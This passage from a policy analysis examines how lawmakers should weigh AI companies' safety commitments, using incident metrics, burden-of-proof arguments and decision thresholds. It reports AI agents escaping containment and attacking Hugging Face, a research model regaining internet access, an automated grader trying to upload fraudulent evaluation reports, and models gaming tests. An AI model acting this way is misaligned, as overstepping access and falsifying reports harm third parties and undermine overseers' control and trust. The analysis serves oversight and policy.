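Both sides have an interest in their own version, so the dismissals do not establish that OpenAI broke its policy. An independent investigator could learn more by examining what the three dismissed employees disclosed, whether their duties allowed it, and how OpenAI had treated employees who mishandled information unrelated to safety. If OpenAI had only reprimanded those employees for similar lapses, its explanation would be much less convincing.

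The dismissals may also make later evidence harder to interpret. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If OpenAI's staff now raise fewer concerns, outsiders cannot assume it is because staff have fewer concerns.

### Disclosures and pauses

Both companies published much of this embarrassing material without a clear legal duty to do so. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its involvement on 20 July, the day it found the connection, and told the public a day later. It also let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigate the agents' behaviour and publish their own report, which a company intent on concealment would not have done.

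Still, OpenAI's disclosures were partly prompted by outside pressure. The company created its disclosure page after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and it acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had published them. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had also sent it a subpoena. We can't tell from the events of 2026 whether OpenAI would have been as open without that pressure.

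The pauses are better evidence because the companies lost time by pausing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the August pause covered some aspects of training. OpenAI also shut down the research model behind the breach, kept its largest planned training run on hold and delayed its next major model, Astra. *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic temporarily paused some training too.

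Astra may be the closest public example of a safety framework changing a release. SmarterX, a company blog, reports that OpenAI slowed the model's release after early tests could not rule out "Critical" capability, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. But the breach became public at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the framework caused. The delay was also short, since Astra was OpenAI's flagship model by mid-October.

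OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused again from 20 September to 1 October. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In June, staff had let a test continue after tracing suspicious activity to it, but in September a comparable warning led the company to stop its most advanced work. The September incident also shows that the August fixes had not fully worked.

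Anthropic's delay in November was different, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most 7% of the six weeks.

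The estimate comes from a model of future AI progress, so the exact number is not very reliable, but a large gap is plausible if other research continues. The estimate suggests that a pause by one company does little to delay dangerous AI. The pause could still be worthwhile if Anthropic fixes serious weaknesses in those weeks. Outsiders could judge this only if they knew what Anthropic planned to fix and whether it had done so before training began.

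### Why counting incidents misleads

OpenAI's 19 published cases do not show that it is more dangerous than a company that has published none. The number that the public sees depends on three things:

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one company has 30 incidents in a year, detects 80% of them and publishes 75% of those it detects, or 18 incidents. A second company has 200 incidents, detects 10% and publishes 10% of those, or 2 incidents. The second company has almost seven times as many incidents but looks nine times safer. Ranking companies by their published totals would penalize the one with better monitoring and give it a reason to publish less.

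Collections of AI incident reports still depend largely on what becomes public. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades each case by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop it, which is more informative than a bare total. But it relies mostly on public reports, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept quiet or never caught. The OECD's incident monitor also depends on publicity. For example, its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classifies the events from a news article.

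Use of AI is also growing. If the number of incidents doubles while companies run five times as many agent tasks, the incident rate per task has fallen by 60%. The public may still face more danger in total, so both the rate and the total matter. The rate should also be measured against the occasions when harm was possible. Anthropic's four cases in 481 million transcripts are weak evidence of the risk in the tests where a model had a chance to do harm.

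The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and projects in 10 of its 122 test runs, or about 8%, according to SmarterX. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. These counts do not show which model is safer without the number of runs for each, because a single run can contain several actions.

### Better measures

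Time to detection is the interval between an event and the developer noticing it. OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong after its agents entered Hugging Face, and more than two months to find the cryptocurrency payment. On 6 October, an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation, and OpenAI had published that by 16 October. A working control should produce this kind of improvement, though one case does not establish a trend. Searching old records can increase the average time to detection, because it turns up events that nobody noticed for months. Companies should therefore report what live monitoring caught separately from what later searches found, or they will have a reason not to search.

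Time to notification is the time between a developer learning of an incident and telling those affected. It was about a day or less for Hugging Face. For the Medicare breach, we can't distinguish slow monitoring from slow reporting without separate dates for detection and notification. The EU code's deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so a company can't miss them if it never detects one. Publishing time to detection alongside time to notification would expose this weakness.

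An incident that recurs after a fix suggests that the company may not have understood what went wrong. OpenAI's agents regained internet access two days after the company finished its July repairs, and a research model got online again in September. A repeat is less damning if the company catches it sooner and it does less harm. OpenAI has since set a standard that an auditor could check. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

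The share of incidents that outsiders found first is perhaps the hardest measure for a company to manipulate. Hugging Face, the Nightingale Collective and Wiedermann-Moeller all found activity that OpenAI had missed or not fully described. With enough cases, the overlap between outside and inside discoveries could even give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain unknown, using a method that ecologists apply to animal populations:

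estimated total = (found by the company × found by outsiders) ÷ found by both

If a company and outsiders independently found 20 and 10 incidents, and 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40. The two lists contain 25 different incidents, so about 15 would still be undiscovered. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every incident is equally easy to find. In practice, conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Outsiders also cannot find an incident that never left a company's own network.

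## Who should carry the burden of proof, and how strong must the evidence be?

Lawmakers will have to judge AI companies' commitments while some of the evidence is missing. They need to decide who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and how probable failure must be before they act. People often use "burden of proof" for both. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) separates them for court cases, with one rule for who loses when a party brings too little evidence or the evidence on both sides is equally strong, and another for how strong the evidence must be. A legislature could also decide them separately. For example, it could make companies produce the evidence and still pass a law on a 10% chance of failure, or leave campaigners to produce it and require near certainty.

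### Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive?

The case for putting the burden of proof on those who want a law is that laws restrict what people may do, mistaken laws can be hard to repeal, and no company can prove that its promises will never fail. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who took this position on AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep the existing rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

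Anthropic's draft federal AI bill, which Politico published in October 2026, applies the same idea to individual models. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). But the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model. Anthropic promised to revise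 the draft after a backlash, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

European law is more favourable to the regulator because it upholds a measure in close cases. Under its principle of proportionality, a suitable and necessary measure is acceptable if its burden "does not clearly outweigh its benefit", according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026).

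The case for putting the burden on companies is that they hold the evidence. If there can be no law without proof, companies gain by keeping quiet. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers, because an opponent could later use the documents in court. People harmed by AI already face this problem. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, American law generally makes them prove that a well-established precaution would have prevented the harm. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, adds that they may struggle even to recognise that an AI system was responsible.

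However, a duty to prove that a model is safe could amount to a ban, because nobody yet knows how to prove it. *Reframing the burden of proof*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should carry the burden, but one reader who agreed preferred the phrase "burden of evidence". That reader expected companies to show how hard they had looked for problems and that they had found none. Another reader feared that strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a less responsible one go first.

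Proving that a company kept a promise is much easier than proving that a model is safe. A developer can produce the test results and logs from the week of a release, but outsiders often cannot. The developer would have more trouble proving that the promise changed its behaviour.

### Making companies disclose first

A middle position requires companies to produce the evidence and those who want a stricter law to use it to make their case. Casper and colleagues defend this by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (like a ban on a food ingredient), from process regulation, which governs how they go about it (like a nutrition label requirement). They argue that a poor understanding of the risks can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules, because these supply the missing information. They propose 15 process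 measures, including model registration, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

California's SB 53 already does part of this. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would set national requirements for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

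Disclosing first is the fairest of the three arrangements, because each side has to provide only what it can. But how well it works depends on the quality of the evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A legislature that relied on such audits would learn little from the extra paperwork.

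### How probable must failure be?

Suppose lawmakers have seen the evidence and are still unsure. Let p be the probability that the commitments are failing, L the loss from leaving failing commitments in place, and C the cost of a law that turns out to be unneeded. If lawmakers wait, their expected loss is p × L. If they legislate, and the law works, their expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Legislating is therefore better when

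p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of failure above which legislating is better than waiting. The values of p, L and C from here on are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, L equals C and the threshold is 50%. If leaving failing commitments in place is nine times as bad as passing an unneeded law, the threshold falls to 10%. The same reasoning gives a higher threshold for criminal trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) shows that if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90%.

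Kaplow thinks the best probability threshold for rules that govern future conduct, such as licences, may be far above or far below 50%, although many people feel that a law needs at least a 50% chance of being necessary. He thinks these rules are closely comparable to medical decisions, where nobody would fix one percentage for all operations. A doctor weighs how much the treatment would help a sick patient against how much it would hurt a healthy one.

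Few laws would remove the whole loss. If a law removes only a third of it, L/3 replaces L in the formula. With L at 9C, the threshold becomes C / (C + 3C), or 25%.

| Loss from failing commitments | Threshold if the law removes all of it | Threshold if the law removes a third |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to C | 50% | 75% |
| 3C | 25% | 50% |
| 9C | 10% | 25% |
| 99C | 1% | 3% |

These thresholds are slightly too low because they count the law's cost only when the law was unneeded, but companies must pay to comply either way. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes a version of the medical formula that counts a treatment's harm for every patient who receives it, sick or not. For the law that removes a third of 9C, this version raises the threshold from 25% to 33%.

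A safer method is to assign a harm value to all four outcomes. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* does this for a disease, assigning 95 to leaving a sick person untreated, 15 to treating a sick person, 5 to treating a healthy person and 0 to leaving a healthy person untreated. Treating a sick person reduces the harm by 80 rather than 95, so doctors should treat when the probability of disease is above 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

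Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. Suppose an AI disaster would cause a loss of 900C, and failing commitments would add a 1% chance of one. L is then 1% of 900C, or 9C. A sceptic who then lowers p because disasters are unlikely is double counting, because L already includes the 1%.

"Failing" must also mean the same thing when estimating the probability of failure, p, and the resulting loss, L. Some company has almost certainly broken some promise, since xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework, but the loss from a late document is small. A campaigner who combines the high probability of a broken promise with the loss from a catastrophe can justify almost any law.

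### How much should one finding change the estimate?

Lawmakers will rarely get decisive proof, so they need to know how far a modest finding should move them. Suppose they start with a 40% chance that the commitments are failing, and then a company misses an important deadline. The useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the missed deadline is if the commitments are failing than if they are working. The encyclopedia gives the rule for using it:

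odds after the finding = likelihood ratio × odds before it

A 40% probability that the commitments have failed is odds of 2 to 3. If a missed deadline is three times as likely when commitments have failed as when they have succeeded, observing one raises the odds to 6 to 3, and the probability of failure to about 67%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 industries with similar commitments, 40 are failing and 60 are working. If 60% of the failing industries and 20% of the working ones miss the deadline, then 24 failing and 12 working industries miss it. So 24 of the 36 that miss it, or 67%, are failing. Someone who considered only the 20% rate among working industries might wrongly conclude that an industry that missed the deadline is 80% likely to be failing. This mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, ignores how many industries were working in the first place.

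With the same figures, 16 failing industries and 48 working ones would meet the deadline, so p would fall from 40% to 25% if it were met. Anyone who would treat a company's lack of an auditor on 31 December as a sign that the Joint Commitment is failing should also become more confident in it if all six companies have hired one.

The finding affects the decision only if it moves p across the threshold. If L equals C, the threshold is 50%, so a rise from 40% to 67% crosses it. If L is 9C, 40% was already above the threshold, and lawmakers would have gained nothing by waiting for the deadline.

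The 40% is the weakest number here. The record of other industries is a natural basis for it, but someone who picks the American chemical code will start higher than someone who picks Britain's salt programme. Lawmakers can try several starting figures. The same missed deadline would raise a figure of 20% to 43% and a figure of 60% to 82%. Both results exceed a threshold of 25%, so the disagreement about where to start no longer matters once the deadline has been missed. It still matters if the threshold is 50%, because only the second result exceeds it.

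### Why related signals must not count twice

A second finding, also three times as likely if the commitments have failed, would raise p from 67% to 86%, but only if it were independent of the first. Courts have made serious mistakes by assuming independence. In 1964 police in Los Angeles arrested a couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, who resembled witnesses' descriptions of two robbers. At their trial, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of features such as a beard, a moustache, blond hair and a ponytail, and calculated that one couple in 12 million would have them all. The jury convicted them. California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict, partly because the features weren't independent, since men with beards often have moustaches.

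In Britain, a paediatrician told a jury that the chance of two sudden infant deaths in a family like Sally Clark's was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one death, 1 in 8,543, as if the two deaths were independent, although shared genes or surroundings can put a whole family at risk. The jury convicted her of murdering her sons, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

Pieces of evidence about AI companies are often not independent of each other. A company that publishes no safety framework will also lose marks for having no risk thresholds and no procedure for stopping. The scorecards that graded these companies relied heavily on the same public documents, so three bad grades may reflect a single failure to publish. Two companies that weaken the same safeguard in the same month may be responding to the same competitor.

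To avoid double counting, an evaluator should ask how much more likely the second finding is if the commitments have failed than if they have not, given the first finding. If the answer is 1.2 times rather than three, p rises from 67% to 71%. If the second finding only repeats the first, p stays at 67%. Evidence of good faith should be treated the same way. If six companies each announce an auditor because the White House set a date, their announcements should count as fewer than six independent signs of good faith.

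Missing evidence can matter more than all the evidence already presented. Fenton and Neil modelled the Clark case as a network of linked probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their results. In their model, the evidence at trial raised the probability of guilt from about 8% to 70%. Evidence that one son had been ill, which emerged only at the appeal, reduced it to less than 0.5%.

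### The dispute over evidence-based policy

That reversal seems to support people who want more evidence before anyone legislates. In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks used to justify it should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can delay action and so prevent the evidence from appearing. They also argue that the existing evidence is systematically biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Gradual social harms are harder to measure than a model's test scores. Unprecedented disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.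 Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI.

Casper and colleagues note that a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and that opponents of climate policy made similar appeals in 1990. They add that the 2024 article did not list business affiliations held by five of its authors. These are reasons to examine a call for more evidence closely, but they do not refute it. A tobacco company could use a sound principle in bad faith, and in other cases the evidence really is thin.

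The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) discuss thresholds for disclosure, outside assessment and reports of harmful events, and want these thresholds to be adaptable and to suit each policy's purpose. Casper and colleagues would call all three process regulation, and they accept that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules.

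How much proof a costly rule needs is still disputed. The decision rule partly supports the 2024 article, because a higher C raises the threshold. But a higher L lowers it, and a standard based only on how committal the policy is omits L. Calvin made much the same complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, which would have the court weigh the cost of blocking a model without requiring it to weigh the cost of releasing it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a better standard, in which the evidence an assessor requires depends on how severe and how reversible an error would be, and on what the alternatives are.

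### When nobody knows the size of the loss

One objection is that nobody knows L. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to check them against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its open problems how to define acceptable risk and how to make trade-offs when many effects are hard to quantify.

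Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by asking how large L would have to be to justify legislating. Legislating is better whenever L/C is greater than (1 − p)/p. If p is 40%, the loss need only be more than 1.5 times the cost of an unneeded law. The threshold rises to four times the cost if p is 20%, and to 19 times if p is 5%. People who cannot agree on a figure for L may still agree that it is more than 1.5 times C.

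*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests a similar check: whether the same action is justified under every credible possibility. If credible estimates of L run from 3C to 100C, a p of 40% justifies the law across that whole range. If they start at half of C, the threshold at that end is 67%, so a p of 40% is too low there and more evidence would be worth having.

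A different problem is that extreme losses push the threshold close to zero. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt progress toward superintelligence. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign. Wrongly halting would forfeit AI's economic, scientific and medical benefits and risk falling behind countries that carry on. If L is a million times C, the threshold is about one in a million, and evidence about whether companies keep their promises hardly matters. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a regulator who greatly overestimates the probability or severity of such an event. Under this rule, that regulator would legislate on almost any suspicion.

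Opponents can make the same argument, because C might also include the catastrophe if a law slowed careful developers and let a reckless one take the lead. When the possible losses on both sides are enormous and unmeasured, the formula gives no usable answer.

Counting only the part of the loss that a particular law would prevent keeps a weak law from being justified by the size of the danger alone. Suppose failing commitments add a 1% chance of a disaster costing 9,000C, which makes L 90C and the threshold about 1%. If the proposed law would cut that chance only from 1% to 0.99%, it saves 0.9C, and the threshold rises to 53%. This does not settle the matter for someone who puts no limit on the badness of extinction, because any reduction in the risk then outweighs any cost. The case for a law is stronger if it also meets the threshold for a disaster whose size people can estimate, such as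 a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals.

### Why a light law needs less proof

The threshold depends on the particular law, so a single standard of proof for "regulation" makes little sense. Suppose failing commitments would cause losses of 90 units. A licensing regime would prevent 60 of them but cause losses of 30 if it were unneeded, so its threshold is 30 / (30 + 60), or 33%. A disclosure law would prevent only 9 but cause a loss of only 1 if it were unneeded, so its threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

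When p is above 33%, both laws are better than nothing, and lawmakers who can pass only one should choose the one with the larger expected benefit. On these figures, that is disclosure until p reaches about 36%, and licensing after that. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two comparable thresholds for doctors, who should do nothing below the lower one, run a test between the two, and treat above the higher one. Disclosure corresponds to the test, and it is worth more than the 9 units suggest because what companies reveal may move p a long way in either direction. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring AI risk, arranges a regulator's responses in similar steps, so that a higher estimate of risk can never lead to a weaker response.

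Casper and colleagues call the downside of one such measure, a duty to register large models, "practically negligible". That is fair for registration alone, but a disclosure law can have other downsides. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If passing either one turned out to be a mistake, the harm would include the loss of whatever protection those state laws would have given. Either bill would therefore need more proof than its reporting duties alone suggest.

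## What is the risk of waiting for harm before legislating?

Governments that wait for better evidence about AI leave the public exposed in the meantime, but if they act before they understand the danger, they may pass rules that do not work and are hard to remove. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. AI's abilities grow quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. The review makes no policy recommendations, so governments have to decide how to weigh these risks.

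### Why visible harm is a poor trigger

Waiting for accidents works reasonably well when the first ones are small, have a clear cause and leave time for a remedy. The first AI accidents may not meet these conditions. A new AI model can reach users around the world within days, whereas a chemical leak endangers the people near one plant. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Some mistakes are also permanent, because a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded.

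Other harms, such as the illness that Laverty and colleagues linked to England's slower salt reduction, build up without any single event to alarm the public.

AI companies themselves do not always wait for harm before adding safeguards. In 2025, several added them to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

A disaster is also a bad moment to write a law. In September 2026, Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, said the Senate should return to Washington if a "catastrophic event" involving AI happened before the November elections, but that Congress should otherwise take up the issue after them (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). Senators called back in an emergency would have to resolve within days questions they had left unresolved for months. People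 who worry about badly written laws therefore have a reason to oppose making a disaster the trigger for legislation.

### What a delay costs

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a severe AI event each month, and a law takes 18 months to come into force after lawmakers decide to act. The chance of getting through any one month safely is 0.99, so

chance of an event within n months = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Over 18 months this comes to about 17%. If lawmakers wait another year before deciding, the public is unprotected for 30 months and the chance rises to about 26%. Nobody knows the real monthly risk, and it may change as models improve, but the same calculation works for other figures.

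| Monthly chance of an event | Chance before the law applies, deciding now | Chance before the law applies, deciding in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 3% |
| 1% | 17% | 26% |
| 3% | 42% | 60% |

An eighteen-month delay is not a pessimistic assumption. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after the governor signed it, and the legislature needed time to pass it before that. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the European Commission could not enforce its rules for the most powerful models until August 2026.

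However, the table overstates the risk added by waiting, because it treats every event before the law applies as one the law would have prevented. Suppose the monthly risk is 1% and the law would remove only a third of it. Over five years, the chance of at least one event would be about 45% with no law, 37% if lawmakers decided now and 39.5% if they decided in a year. The year's delay would then add 2.5 percentage points instead of more than nine. That is still a large increase if the event is a catastrophe, but anyone who uses the larger figure has to show that the law would prevent almost all such events.

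Lawmakers also learn little from waiting if no harm occurs. If the monthly risk of harm is 1%, there is an 89% chance that a year will pass without any. If lawmakers initially thought there was a 40% chance that the risk was that high and a 60% chance that it was zero, a year without harm should lower the 40% only to 37%.

### When waiting pays

Waiting is worthwhile if it brings information that could change the decision before too much harm is done. The licensing law in the earlier example would prevent losses of 60 units if the companies' commitments were failing and cause losses of 30 if they were working. If the chance of failure is 40%, the expected loss is 18 units from passing the law now (60% of 30) and 24 from never passing it (40% of 60).

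Lawmakers could also wait to see whether the companies meet an important deadline. In the earlier group of 100 industries, 24 of the 40 failing ones and 12 of the 60 working ones would miss it. The probability of failure would be above the law's 33% threshold only after a missed deadline, so lawmakers would pass the law for only those 36 industries.

This policy imposes an unneeded law on 12 working industries, for a loss of 360 units, but no law on 16 failing ones, for a loss of 960. The average loss is 13.2 units per industry, 4.8 less than if lawmakers had acted at once.

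They then have to subtract the harm done while they waited. The delay matters only for the 24 failing industries that eventually get the law, so waiting is better if it adds less than 20 units of harm in each of them. If the 60 units of preventable loss are spread evenly over five years, a year's wait allows 12 units of loss, so waiting is better. If rapid progress in AI concentrates the same loss in two years, a year's wait allows 30 units, so legislating immediately is better.

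Waiting is pointless if either result would lead to the same decision. If the loss from an unneeded law were 5 units instead of 30, for example, the law would be worth passing whether or not the companies met the deadline.

The Joint Commitment gives companies until 31 December to hire auditors but sets no deadline for the audits. Waiting to see whether the companies hire auditors carries little risk, though hiring one would not prove much. The audits would be more informative, but a government that waits for their results may wait indefinitely.

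### The case for patience

The best reason to wait is that lawmakers may not yet know what to require. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release testing has become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A law that allowed the release of any model that passed today's tests could give official approval to a dangerous one.

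The companies' own rules show how quickly such lists go out of date. OpenAI's original 2023 framework scored models on persuasion, among other risks. Its later version drops persuasion from the main list and adds a separate category for AI self-improvement. A law that copied the 2023 list would have required work on persuasion and might have given self-improvement too little attention. Thresholds based on model size can also go out of date. California and the EU both identify the most powerful models by the computing power used to train them, but developers now improve models largely by letting them use more computing power when they answer. A model just under the legal threshold could therefore become more dangerous without crossing it.

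Regulation can also favour large companies. If complying with a law costs every developer $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. California avoids part of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a company just below that threshold still has a reason to stay there or sell itself to a larger one.

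Strict rules might also push development abroad. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, describes AI as an economic and ideological race with China. If American rules slowed careful developers while less careful ones elsewhere caught up, the public could face the same danger with less control over it. The EU limits this risk by regulating any model sold in its market, wherever the developer is based, but its rules do not cover a model that a company builds and uses only in another country.

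Finally, voluntary practice lets lawmakers see what works before they impose it on everyone. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, using different methods. For example, Meta's framework rules out releasing models rated high risk, while Nvidia scores its models from one to five and sends those with the top score to an independent committee. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wants Congress to find out which self-imposed rules the industry thinks it can work under, perhaps leading to a form of certification. According to research cited in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, self-regulation can be better for society than a law if it avoids the expense of negotiating and administering one. The paper adds that the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on companies making a genuine effort.

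These arguments are strong against writing detailed technical rules into a statute, but weaker against a law that lets an agency set standards and revise them as the science improves. However, such a law gives officials the discretion that Cruz and Londoño distrust, so lawmakers who reject both fixed and flexible rules have few kinds of regulation left to support.

The argument that regulators can learn by waiting also depends on someone checking the results, and Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks. Regulators have been able to learn much more about what companies write than about which practices reduce risk.

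### Does voluntary action weaken support for a law?

The case for waiting depends on lawmakers still wanting to act once they have learned enough, and companies may have an interest in making sure they do not. In a 2019 article for Stanford GSB, the business school where he teaches, Neil Malhotra explains that a company may restrain itself to persuade citizens, activists and politicians that it is solving a problem and that stricter rules are unnecessary.

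Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea in experiments with voters, government officials and activists, whom they reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon. When companies adopted relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

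Officials and activists responded as well as voters, which is striking because both groups might be expected to know that a modest programme can be a political tactic. But the experiments concerned the environment, and people may react differently to a risk of catastrophe. They also measured what people said they wanted, which is not the same as how a legislature votes. And a fall in support for legislation is not always a mistake, because people are right to want less law if a voluntary programme solves most of the problem cheaply.

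If the finding does apply to AI, a commitment signed by every leading developer involves a trade-off. It is safer than a partial one because it leaves no gap in coverage, but it is also the most likely to persuade people that a law is unnecessary, even if its content is weak. September's Joint Commitment should have less of this effect because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

### The September pact and the stalled Senate bill

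On 29 September 2026, the day six company leaders signed the Joint Commitment at the White House, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill on mandatory safety reviews. Senator Cruz blocked it, which any single senator can do under that procedure.

Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

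Roll Call reports that Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he warned against legislating hastily. None of these reported reasons concerned the pact.

Cruz was working on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and those talks had run into trouble well before the signing. On 10 September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), one idea under discussion was a "duty of care",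 under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that by mid-September Trump's opposition to regulation was a further obstacle. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September the window to legislate before the elections was "essentially shut". Early on the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Cruz–Klobuchar talks were at a standstill. Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement.

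This timeline is no evidence that the pact caused the stall. Companies may even have signed the pact partly because they feared a law. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) notes that they signed as calls for tighter guardrails grew.

The pact may still have made it easier for Congress to keep doing nothing. After the White House meeting, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "robust internal controls" and layers of review but did not commit to any legislation. Malhotra's team would predict that response, but Johnson might have said much the same about regulation without the pact. Better evidence would be a lawmaker who had supported a particular bill, dropped it after 29 September and gave the pact as the reason. Some lawmakers kept pressing for action. In October, the most senior Democrat on Cruz's committee proposed her own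 plan for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Cheap ways to learn sooner

Lawmakers have options between a licensing regime and doing nothing. Several smaller measures, some of them in the Senate proposals, would produce evidence while the debate continues.

| Measure | What lawmakers would learn | Main cost | Main weakness |
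|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | How often controls fail, and how soon companies notice | Staff time and some embarrassment | Companies cannot report what they do not detect |
| Access 45 days before release | How a model performs in tests that its developer did not run | Possible delay to a release | The model may behave differently in a test |
| Proof of reasonable care on request | Which precautions a company took, and why | Legal work, and doubt about what counts as reasonable | Officials may not ask |
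| Independent audits | Whether a company's controls work | Fees, and outsiders' access to secrets | The company may define what its controls are for |

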